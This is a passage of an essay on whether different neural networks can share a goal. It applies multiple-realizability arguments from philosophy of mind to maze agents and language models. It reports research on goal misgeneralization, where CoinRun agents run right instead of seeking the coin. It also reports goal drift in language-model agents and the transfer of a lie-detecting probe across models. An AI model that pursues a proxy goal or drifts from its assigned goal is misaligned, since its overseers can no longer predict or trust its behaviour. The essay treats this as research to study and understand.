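# Can Different Neural Networks Share a Goal? Multiple Realizability and the Recurrence of Learned Features

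## Goals, functional roles and realizers

Multiple realizability is the idea that one kind of state can occur in systems whose inner workings differ in kind. Philosophers of mind have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly over pain, hunger and memory. Trained neural networks raise the same issue for goals. Two networks might be trained separately from different random starting weights, and each might then steer an agent toward the exit of a maze. Most observers would say the two networks have the same goal. For that to be true, it may be enough that states in the two networks do the same job, or the networks may also have to do that job by the same internal means.

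Here, a goal is a state of a system that, together with its information about the world, directs its behaviour towards some outcomes and away from others. A system can therefore have a goal but fail to reach it because its information is wrong. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on a text grid. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information off a network's internal state, to reconstruct the model's own map of the grid. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the reconstructed one, so many of the failures look like the result of a poor map rather than a missing goal. The evidence is mostly correlational, though, and when the researchers altered the internal state at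 a single layer, the model's moves did not change.

An observer can still learn a good deal from behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, then put them in mazes containing two objects and counted which one each agent reached first. For 108 of these agents, they tested whether one score per object could summarise the choices. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, although training had not required such consistency. But the scores don't show how a network chooses its moves, and equally successful systems can use very different processes. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of maze pictures by turning each picture into a grid of text and listing paths step by step,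 whereas a person traces the route by eye.

### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the outputs score well, and after that the weights normally stay fixed. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe training as learning weights that implement algorithms, which no programmer wrote and researchers have to work out afterwards.

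Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation. The network computes them from the weights and the current input, so they change from one maze to the next while the weights stay the same.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own state, that the network encodes. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for features in the combined activations of a layer. They treat these activations as the coordinates of a point in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions, where a feature is often a direction. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with it. Usage varies, and *Causality is Key for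 Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features.

A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that carry out an identifiable computation. In a maze agent, some components might locate the exit in the image and pass its position to others that choose the next step. Circuits are more useful to compare than raw weights. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, moves many of the weights but leaves the network's computation exactly the same. Two separately trained networks will almost never have matching weights, and that alone shows very little about whether they work differently.

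### Types, tokens, roles and realizers

The row "1 1 2" contains three numerals if one counts the marks on the page and two if one counts the kinds of numeral. Philosophers call the marks tokens and the kinds types. The two maze agents have two token goals, one in each network. The dispute is over whether those tokens belong to one type, which depends on the criterion used to sort goals into types.

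We can sort things by what they do. A mousetrap is anything that a free mouse enters and does not leave. That pattern of causes and effects is the mousetrap's functional role. A sprung metal bar can fill the role, and so can a box with a one-way door; each is a realizer. Some differences between traps don't make them different kinds of realizer, since a red trap and a green one may catch mice in the same way. The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, who are sceptical of many supposed cases of multiple realization, have devised a four-part test for which differences count.

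The functional role of a state in a network is its pattern of causes and effects, including its links to inputs, other states and behaviour. The realizer is the internal structure that fills that role. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that controls an agent in a maze. During training, a piece of cheese was always near the maze's top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers found that the activations in eleven of these channels tracked the cheese's position.

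To test whether these channels guided the agent, they overwrote them with values recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the values came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations in that layer often drew the agent towards the matching spot in the maze.

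The role here is roughly that of a state that is set when the agent sees the cheese and that steers the agent towards it. The eleven channels are only part of the role's realizer in this network, because moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all eleven channels did. Another network could fill the same role with different channels in a different layer, or with a code that has no map-like layout. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research that starts with a network's components and asks what roles they play from research that starts with a role and looks for the components that fill it.

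### Putnam's argument and Fodor's extension

The philosophical argument began as an attack on the identity theory of mind, which some philosophers defended in the 1950s. According to that theory, each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H2O. The usual example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. If the theory is right, anything that has the mental state also has the brain state, and vice versa.

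The American philosopher Hilary Putnam replied in 1967, in a paper now mostly read as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He argued that a defender of the theory would have to find a physical-chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and molluscs whenever they are in pain, and that could never occur in a creature unable to feel pain. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist, because octopuses and mammals evolved eyes with nearly identical structures from different kinds of cells. But the identity theory covers every psychological state, so one exception would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some state, such as hunger, would have different physical correlates in an octopus and a mammal. He was making a prediction about biology and had no brain measurements from the two animals to support it.

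The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument a canonical form, with two premises and a conclusion. In slightly plainer words:

1. At least some kinds of mental state can have realizers of different physical kinds.
2. If a kind of mental state can have realizers of different physical kinds, it is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
3. Therefore at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

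The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The second premise rests on the logic of identity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of a mass of 1 kilogram and a mass of 2.2 pounds. If these are the same property, nothing could have one without the other. Likewise, if one person could be in pain without C-fibre firing, pain is not C-fibre firing. An identity theorist could answer that pain is the state of having either the octopus's condition or the mammal's, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. A more durable answer accepts separate local identities, one for pain in humans and another for pain in octopuses.

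Putnam proposed functionalism, the view that a state is pain because of its functional role. He modelled an organism as a machine with a table that gives, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each movement. The model defines the states only by their place in the table, so neurons, silicon or anything else could realize them. He also pointed out that similar behaviour is some reason to expect similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to expect similar physical details. Likewise, the maze agents' shared habit of heading for the exit is fair evidence of a shared functional role but poor evidence of shared circuitry.

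David Lewis and David Armstrong, working independently, also started from roles but, unlike Putnam, concluded that the mental state is the realizer. On their view, the role only identifies which state we are talking about. "Pain" means whatever state has the typical causes and effects of pain, and science then discovers that in humans this state is, say, C-fibre firing.

In *Special Sciences*, Jerry Fodor (1974) extended the argument beyond the mind to every science other than basic physics, with economics and psychology as his main cases. Suppose such a science has a law that situations of kind $S_1$ bring about situations of kind $S_2$. Reducing this law to physics, in Fodor's strict sense, requires a physical law that $P_1$ brings about $P_2$, together with two "bridge laws", one matching $S_1$ to $P_1$ and the other matching $S_2$ to $P_2$. He expected the bridge laws to be the difficult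 part.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. The rule concerns monetary exchange, which people have carried out by handing over strings of wampum (shell beads) or dollar bills and by signing cheques. These events have nothing interesting in common physically. The physical side of the bridge law would have to be a long list, $P_1$ or $P_2$ or … or $P_n$, and Fodor denied that such a list is a kind that could figure in a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat, but he did not think it was a law that sunlight-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat.

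Fodor accepted token physicalism, the thesis that every particular event a science describes is a physical event. He denied only that the types used in sciences such as psychology and economics must correspond to physical types. He considered the mismatch an advantage because it explains why the laws of these sciences have exceptions. Sometimes a realizer behaves in a way that the higher-level law does not cover, and the details of that realizer explain why. Economists could avoid the exceptions by recognising a separate kind of money for each physical form it takes, but they would then have no general laws of money left to state. Fodor presented his view as an empirical bet and expected computers to strengthen it, since an automaton might satisfy the descriptions of psychology and none of the descriptions of neurology.

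### Multiple realization and multiple realizability

Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, calls a kind multiply realizable if more than one relevantly different physical realizer "actually or possibly" realizes it. Multiple realization occurs when systems have the same kind of state but different kinds of realizers. Polger's example is memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Multiple realizability is the possibility of this, whether or not it happens. Putnam's argument needs only the possibility, because if two things are identical, one could not exist without the other even in principle.

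A single well-documented pair of trained networks with the same goal but different kinds of mechanism would show that multiple realization is actual, and therefore possible. Finding that a thousand networks all used one mechanism would not show that multiple realization is impossible, because some untried architecture might use another. Such uniformity would still matter a great deal in practice, because people who build safety tools have to deal with the networks that exist.

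The word "realizer" also has a slightly different meaning for neural networks than it does in philosophy. Philosophers often illustrate multiple realizability with one program running on different hardware. Copies of a single network on two makes of chip would fit that example, but the realizers at issue here are features and circuits, so they differ in the computation itself. In the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam argued that systems in different computational states can share a mental state, and he used the point against his own earlier functionalism. If a goal's role included every step of the computation, two networks that computed their moves differently could not share a goal. Any claim that they do share one therefore needs a coarser description of the role and criteria for when two systems have the same goal.

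### Two ways to sort AI goals

Role typing counts two goals as the same kind when they play the same functional role, even if different mechanisms realize them. The maze agents then share a goal if the states that steer them have matching links to what the agents see, to their other states and to how they move. A finding about the goal can therefore carry over from one model to another with a different mechanism. If exit-seeking agents take a new short cut when one opens, a tester can expect the next exit-seeking agent to do the same without looking inside it, though with exceptions of the sort Fodor described. However, the finding doesn't help the tester locate the goal within the network or remove it.

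Realizer typing counts two goals as the same kind only when the same kind of internal structure fills the role. Two exit-seeking agents with different circuits would then have different goals that happen to produce similar behaviour. Engineers could then expect a detector built on one model's activations to work only on models with the same kind of mechanism, and they would have to build a new detector for any other model.

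Researchers can measure how well detectors carry over between models. In *Rift* (2026), researchers trained a probe to recognise lies in one family of language models and applied it unchanged to another, using three families: Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Across the six pairings the average score was 0.933, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lying is not a goal, and the researchers acknowledge that the structure of the prompts accounts for part of the transfer, so the result is only weak evidence about shared mechanisms. Still, it counts against assuming that every new model family will need its own detector.

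## When two systems have the same goal

Anyone looking for multiple realization among goals first needs a way to tell when two systems share one. There are at least four possible criteria, and each reaches further behind the behaviour than the one before it:

1. Tested behaviour: the systems behave alike on every input that someone has tried.
2. All behaviour: they would behave alike on every possible input.
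3. Preferences: they rank outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, in the same way.
4. Planning role: each has an internal state that combines in the same way with its beliefs and its other goals to produce plans.

Two systems can meet one criterion for having the same goal without meeting another. For example, two agents with the same preferences can behave differently if one has a less accurate model of its environment.

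### Behaviour

Comparing how two systems behave in tests is easy, but it can miss a difference in their goals. The standard example comes from early experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it earned the only reward. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that just runs right do equally well on these levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the trained agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues something other than what the reward was for.

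The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to run right. To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it in all 114 cases. The training method also produces a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come, and the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. Even within one trained system, two components had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

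Counting coins alone would have been a poor test, because a result can look like partial success even when it barely exceeds a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the small gap might come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Slightly different training produces agents that do pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, and it went on to collect coins anywhere. Suppose one network seeks coins and another runs right, but their behavior is indistinguishable on the original levels. Their circuits would probably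 differ, because only one network needs to keep track of the coin. That difference would come from their having different goals, so it would not be multiple realization. Anyone who thinks they have found one goal with two mechanisms has to first rule out the possibility that the networks have different goals.

The problem persists with language models. Arghal and colleagues gave their grid-walking agent some grids that contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In other grids, which had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It may have a weak second goal of collecting keys, or the key may just distract it. Someone who looked only at its success rate in the first set of grids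 would have seen no sign of either.

Comparing behaviour on every possible input would separate the coin-seeker from the right-runner, since some levels have the coin on the left, but nobody can run every input. The criterion is also too strict, because two agents with the same goal may take different routes to the exit when both routes are equally short. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that even identical copies of a model can act differently on the same input, because the model picks at random among the options its training left open. They therefore compare repeated runs rather than single replies.

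In another respect, matching behaviour on all inputs is too weak a test for a shared goal. Imagine a mouse in a corridor with cheese at one end. The mouse wants the cheese and sees correctly where it is. A second mouse wants to avoid the cheese but always believes it is at the wrong end. Both mice walk to the cheese wherever the experimenter puts it, even though their goals are opposite. Behaviour identifies a goal only when we also assume something about what the system believes.

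### Preferences

Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, care about three outcomes, A, B and C. The table gives the utility each agent assigns to each outcome, and each agent's expected utility for a gamble with a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C.

| Agent | A | B | C | Even gamble on A or C | Choice between B and the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | Gamble |
| Y | 5 | 7 | 11 | 8 | Gamble |
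| Z | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | B |

All three agents like C best and A least. X and Y also agree about every gamble, because Y's utilities are X's doubled with 5 added. Any change of the form $u' = au + b$, with $a$ greater than zero, changes the expected utility of every gamble in the same way and so never changes which of two gambles comes out ahead. Z agrees with the others about the sure outcomes only. The difference lies in how far B is along the way from A to C:

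$$\frac{u(B)-u(A)}{u(C)-u(A)}$$

This fraction is 1/3 for X and Y, and 2/3 for Z. X and Y will give up a guaranteed B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is more than 1/3, while Z requires a chance of more than 2/3. By the preference criterion, X and Y have the same goal and Z has a different one, though the difference shows only in choices that involve gambles.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, develop this point into a general account, using the distinction in linguistics between syntax, or form, and meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but have the same meaning. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, they treat the reward function as the form of a goal. The goal's meaning is a preference among policies, which are rules that assign an action to each situation. A reward of 7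 has meaning only through the policies that the whole reward function ranks above others, so two sets of numbers can mean the same thing, as X's and Y's do.

Reward shaping can change the form of a reward while leaving the best behaviour unchanged. Someone who wants to run a marathon in under four hours might reward themselves for each day's improvement on the day before. With that reward alone, the best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again for ever. Penalising slipping back as well fixes this. In general, the designer gives each state a score and adds the difference between the new score and the old one to the reward, so that going round in a circle adds nothing overall. Two agents could therefore train on quite different rewards and still learn to pursue the same thing.

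Some goals cannot be expressed by a Markov reward function, which depends only on the agent's latest step. Suppose the goal is to follow any one of a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses this goal if every acceptable policy has a higher expected total reward, counted from the start, than every other policy available in the environment. Abel and Ho report an informal theorem that, for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward function can do this.

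Rewards for individual moves cannot express the goal "always move in the same direction", as a version with two rooms shows. An agent passes through each room once and leaves by the left or the right. It earns $p$ for left and $q$ for right in the first room, and $r$ for left and $s$ for right in the second. The acceptable policies, left-left and right-right, earn $p+r$ and $q+s$. The unacceptable ones, left-right and right-left, earn $p+s$ and $q+r$. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have a larger total. But each pair adds up to $p+q+r+s$, so no choice of rewards works.

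Abel and Ho state the theorem too strongly, as if it held in every finite environment. It fails when there is only one situation to act in, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest can then express any set of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which contains the original proof, establishes only that inexpressible sets exist in some environments. Such sets are not rare, though. The researchers drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible.

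Richer states or rewards can get around the limit. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), enlarging the state can resolve one of the counterexamples. In the two rooms, the second room's state only needs to include the direction the agent took in the first. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that rewards made of several numbers can pick out every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. The limit therefore applies to one notation for goals, and two agents can share the goal of always moving in one direction even if that notation can't express it. This makes preferences a better test than reward functions of whether two agents share a goal.

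### The planning role

Preferences don't determine how a system arrives at its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, which Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson took from Aristotle, that an action done for a reason has two premises behind it, one corresponding to the agent's goal and the other to the agent's view of how to attain it. On this view, a goal is a separate part that can stay the same while beliefs change. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that stretching helps, and starts to stretch without a new goal or any practice at stretching.

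Goals also combine in a way that behaviours do not. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that can take one route to collect a blue piece of cheese and then a big one, or another to collect a pink piece and then the big one. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the big cheese, so it misses both small pieces. A rat that combines the two goals before it plans will find a path that collects all three. Two systems could behave the same way on each original task, but if only one has separable goals, only that one would manage the combined task.

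The devaluation test, which dates from the 1980s, is psychologists' standard way to tell goals from habits. An experimenter trains an animal to do something for a reward, then makes the reward unattractive and checks whether the animal still does it. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze experiments on rats, describes the most common version, in which the experimenter pairs the food with an injection that makes the rat ill.

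Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used a gentler method in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the final stage of training, some mice had two days of practice and the others had seven. Before one test, each mouse's cage held an unlimited supply of the flavour it had been working for. Before another, it held the other flavour, to control for fullness. The mice then had ten minutes at the lever with no drinks on offer, so that they could not learn from the results of pressing. The mice with little practice pressed much less after filling up on their own flavour than after filling up on the other, while the heavily practised mice pressed about equally in both tests. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had linked to habits, heavily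 practised mice became sensitive to the value of the drink again.

Both groups had learned to press the lever, but the current value of the drink controlled the pressing in only one. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of such studies, notes that in many of them actions did not become habits even after extensive training.

Devaluation tests only one of the two premises. In the belief–desire framework that *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* applies to rats, a goal-directed animal must also change its behaviour when its action stops producing the outcome. Manusky and colleagues tested this by delivering a free drink every 20 seconds and restarting the timer whenever a mouse pressed the lever. The heavily practised mice pressed more than the others and so received fewer drinks.

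The test is harder to apply to a neural network. A maze agent with fixed weights and no memory has no way to learn that the cheese has gone bad. It will carry on as before, which reveals nothing about how it chooses its moves. It can still use information about where the cheese is, so it has a goal in the sense used here, but that goal plays a more limited role in planning than a lightly trained mouse's goal does. If sharing a goal requires that it play the same role in planning, the mouse and the network do not share the goal of reaching food.

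Experimenters can run the test on a language-model agent by stating in its prompt that coins are now worthless, but a change in behaviour might then show only that the model follows instructions. Schulz and Scheuber, writing about psychiatric states in machines, distinguish changes that come from a description in the input from changes that come from the results of the machine's own actions. A better test would let the agent learn from its own actions that coins no longer earn anything. Experimenters can also compare the agent with an exact copy that never learned this, which they can't do with mice.

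### Whether goals are there to measure

Nicholas Shea's *Representation and Agency* (2026) distinguishes outcome-directedness from goal-directedness. A system is outcome-directed if its behaviour reliably brings about certain outcomes. It is goal-directed if it also has real internal representations of its goals and calculates with them. Behavioural experiments can establish outcome-directedness, and if the system chooses between enough gambles, they can reveal a full set of preferences. The planning-role criterion requires goal-directedness in Shea's sense, so applying it takes evidence from inside the system, such as results from the probes that researchers have begun to use on language-model agents.

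Shea's main argument is that agents need coherence as well as goals. A person at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends has to weigh one against the other in a fairly stable way. Sacrificing respect for food at one moment and food for respect the next would undermine both aims. When we infer goals from patterns of behaviour, the behaviour must already have some coherence, because otherwise there would be no pattern to interpret. Internal representations of goals don't guarantee coherence, because a network could represent each of several goals clearly and still trade them off erratically.

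Two agents might have all the same goals but weigh them differently. A single agent's goals may also change over time. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), researchers asked agents at the end of long simulations what their goal was. The longer the agents had spent on an instrumental task, the further their answers moved from their original goal, and some described a hybrid of that goal and a competing one. A claim that two agents share a goal therefore needs to specify when they share it.

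Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that there is any objective fact to compare. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), they direct much of their argument at a measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It records how much better we can predict an agent's choices by supposing that it pursues a given outcome, with some degree of reliability, than by supposing that it chooses at random. Take a mouse that walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeker also gives a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is

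$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

The figure for a random choice between two directions is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always walks away from it, because its behaviour is just as far from chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for cases like the second mouse, but without it two systems with opposite goals can get the same score.

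Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more basic difficulty, which is that the behaviour seen so far may fit more than one description of a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, it may want to eat the cheese now or only secure it for later, and cream cheese may or may not count. We can always add a further condition to the description. The calculations also become intractable once several agents respond to one another. Looking inside the system does not help, in their view, because goals are multiply realizable. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the model someone uses to study it, rather than a property of the system.

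The experiment only weakly supports this. Raw weights are a poor basis for comparing networks, as the swapped-neuron example showed. Sorting points into two classes also doesn't involve pursuing outcomes or making plans.

MacDermott and colleagues mostly answer the question about the cheese. They accept that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer measures, and they treat the score as the evidence that those variables provide about a system's goals. The observer chooses which outcomes to compare, but the agent's behaviour then determines the result. We can swap the pieces of cheese to find out whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece, and two observers who disagree about philosophy will see the same behaviour. The permeable wall in CoinRun was a test of this kind. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers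 state their assumptions. Their argument still counts against the idea that each system has one correct and complete description of its goal, which a good enough instrument could find. Claims that two systems share a goal can be objective, but only relative to a stated set of outcomes and situations.

### Grain

How often two systems share a goal depends largely on grain, which is how finely we sort goals into kinds. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. If having the same goal means having the same favourite outcome, there are only ten possible goals, and many pairs of systems will match. If it means ranking all ten outcomes alike, there are 3,628,800 possible goals, even without ties. If it also means agreeing about every gamble over those outcomes, two separately trained networks would almost never share a goal, because once we fix the utilities of the best and worst outcomes, the utilities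 of the other eight must match exactly.

How finely we should distinguish goals depends on what we want to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. We can imagine a second agent with the same training record that prefers the red line. "Reach the yellow line" describes both agents well enough if we only run them in the original mazes, but if we plan to put them somewhere new, we should treat their goals as different.

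How finely we describe goals also affects how much multiple realization we can find. If the descriptions are coarse, it is easy to find pairs of systems that share a goal and work differently inside, but the shared goal supports few predictions about what they will do in new situations. Finer descriptions support much better predictions but leave far fewer pairs with a shared goal in which to look for different mechanisms.

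## Polger and Shapiro's test for multiple realization

No two brains are exactly alike, and neither are two separately trained networks. If any internal difference were enough for multiple realization, it would be everywhere and there would be no need to argue about it. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think philosophers debated the idea for decades without working out which differences count. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they start from what philosophers wanted to use the idea for. Putnam used it to argue against the identity theory of mind. On their test, a difference between two systems therefore counts only if it is at least an apparent obstacle to identifying the state they share with a single kind of physical state.

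Most variation does not amount to multiple realization. In *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, Polger and Shapiro mention two crows whose wings have different numbers of feathers. This difference does not mean that the crows have two ways of realizing a wing. Human brains also vary, for example in how many cells they have, and someone who thinks that pain is a kind of brain process can accept this without giving up that view.

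### The four conditions

Polger and Shapiro's four-part test, which they call the Official Recipe, uses two ways of sorting things into kinds. In one of them, $S_1$, the two systems are supposed to be the same. This might be psychology's classification of mental states. In the other, $S_2$, they are supposed to differ, and this might be neuroscience's classification of brain mechanisms. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

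1. Sameness: As and Bs belong to the same kind in $S_1$.
2. Difference: As and Bs belong to different kinds in $S_2$.
3. Relevance: the factors that separate As from Bs in $S_2$ are among the factors that group them together in $S_1$.
4. More than individual variation: the relevant difference between As and Bs in $S_2$ is distinct from any variation between them within their shared kind in $S_1$.

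Marion Godman, in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, finds the book's example of watches the most helpful. Mechanical and quartz watches are both watches, but watchmakers can also classify them separately. A mechanical watch is powered by winding, and a device called an escapement controls its movement. A quartz watch has a battery and a vibrating crystal. These differences are relevant because each watch keeps time by supplying energy and releasing it at a steady rate. They are also more than individual variation, such as one watch running a little faster than another, because a mechanical watch and a quartz watch could keep exactly the same time and still work differently.

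The sameness and difference conditions require the two watches to be alike in some respects and different in others. The other two conditions require them to be what Polger and Shapiro call "differently the same", meaning that the features that set them apart also make each of them a watch.

The table gives the results for the artefacts that Polger and Shapiro discuss, some of which come from a 2000 paper by Shapiro.

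| Pair | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical and quartz watches | Pass | They keep time by different mechanisms |
| Waiter's and winged corkscrews | Pass | They remove corks by different mechanical principles |
| Watch and hourglass | Fail sameness | An hourglass is not enough like a watch |
| Corkscrews with handles of different colours | Fail relevance | Colour has nothing to do with removing corks |
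| Steel and aluminium corkscrews | Fail relevance | Both metals have the properties that removing a cork requires |
| Corkscrews with handles of slightly different lengths | Fail on individual variation | Length is relevant, but small differences occur within one kind |
| Fast and slow watches | Fail on individual variation | The difference is between individual watches, not kinds of watch |

Similar behaviour is not enough to meet the sameness condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Polger and Shapiro insist that two systems can behave alike in the same circumstances without having the same psychological function. One child may remember that twelve twelves are 144, while another works it out by adding. A psychologist would classify the first process as recall and the second as calculation, even though the answers are the same, so the children are not multiple realizers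 of a single psychological process. The coin-seeking and right-running agents in CoinRun fail the sameness condition for the same reason.

### Eyes and colour vision

Natural examples are harder to judge, and Polger and Shapiro have changed their minds about one of them. Humans have camera eyes, with a single lens, while insects have compound eyes, made of many small units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro argued in a 2012 paper that these are not multiple realizers. The two kinds of eye do the same thing in the same way if described coarsely, but do different things if described finely, because they are sensitive to different ranges of light. Polger and Shapiro called them "differently different". In their 2016 book, they decided that camera and compound eyes do pass the test.

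They also reworded the condition on individual variation. In 2012 the relevant variation between the realizers had to be "greater than" the individual differences within the shared kind, whereas in 2016 it only had to be "distinct from" them. The older wording requires comparing amounts, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure a difference in the design of two eyes against a difference in how well they see. The newer wording avoids this problem, but it probably doesn't explain the new verdict on eyes, because the 2012 argument was about whether the two eyes do the same thing in different ways at all. The new verdict depends more on the grain of description. A fly and a person both see if we describe seeing coarsely enough, and their eyes work differently if we describe the mechanisms in more detail.

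Polger and Shapiro are stricter about human colour vision, which depends on light-sensitive proteins called opsins in the cone cells of the retina. The "red" opsin comes in more than one version. *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (Aizawa, 2022) compares a version with the amino acid serine at position 180 to one with alanine there. The two absorb light best at slightly different wavelengths. Men with either version can pass the Ishihara test, in which people pick out coloured numerals, so they have normal colour vision by the usual standard. Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett conclude that normal colour vision has more than one realizer.

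Polger and Shapiro reply that the case fails the test's condition on individual variation, because a more sensitive test shows that people with different opsins match colours slightly differently. The difference in the proteins therefore causes ordinary differences between people with normal colour vision, rather than being a second way of having it. Polger and Shapiro also doubt that the example concerns a psychological state. Normal colour vision, in the sense they discuss, means being able to match almost any colour by mixing three lights. They compare this to being graceful, an effect that can have many causes. Aizawa answers that people still have normal colour vision when asleep, and that the ability to match colours presumably depends on a perceptual capacity.

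Aizawa and Gillett have a better example in transducin, a protein that acts after an opsin has absorbed light. Variation in transducin therefore doesn't affect which wavelengths the eye absorbs, so it should not change a person's ability to tell colours apart. If so, Polger and Shapiro can't dismiss the variation on the grounds that it produces individual differences in colour vision. But Aizawa infers from known mutations that transducin molecules probably differ in the relevant properties, and does not report measurements of those properties. Polger and Shapiro could also ask whether two slightly different versions of one protein belong to different kinds.

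### Rewired ferrets

Philosophers often cite plasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself, as proof of multiple realization. For instance, after nerve damage, cells in the touch area of a monkey's brain may start to respond to a different part of the hand. Polger and Shapiro do not count this as multiple realization because the cells' function has changed, so the case does not meet the sameness condition.

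In a more dramatic example, neuroscientists rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets so that signals from the right half of the visual field went to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* (Fang 2018) describes how the two areas of cortex usually differ. Visual cortex has columns of cells that respond to lines at particular angles, and a two-dimensional map of the retina. Auditory cortex has no such columns, and its map of the cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear, is one-dimensional. Yet the rewired ferrets could see with their auditory cortex. The experimenters had trained them to respond one way to sounds and another to sights, and they gave the visual response to things on their right. They could also make out striped patterns.

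Polger and Shapiro offer two arguments against counting this as multiple realization. One is that the rewired ferrets missed some of the fainter and finer stripes that normal ferrets could detect. Polger and Shapiro therefore deny that the two groups had the same visual capacity, which would mean that the case fails the sameness condition.

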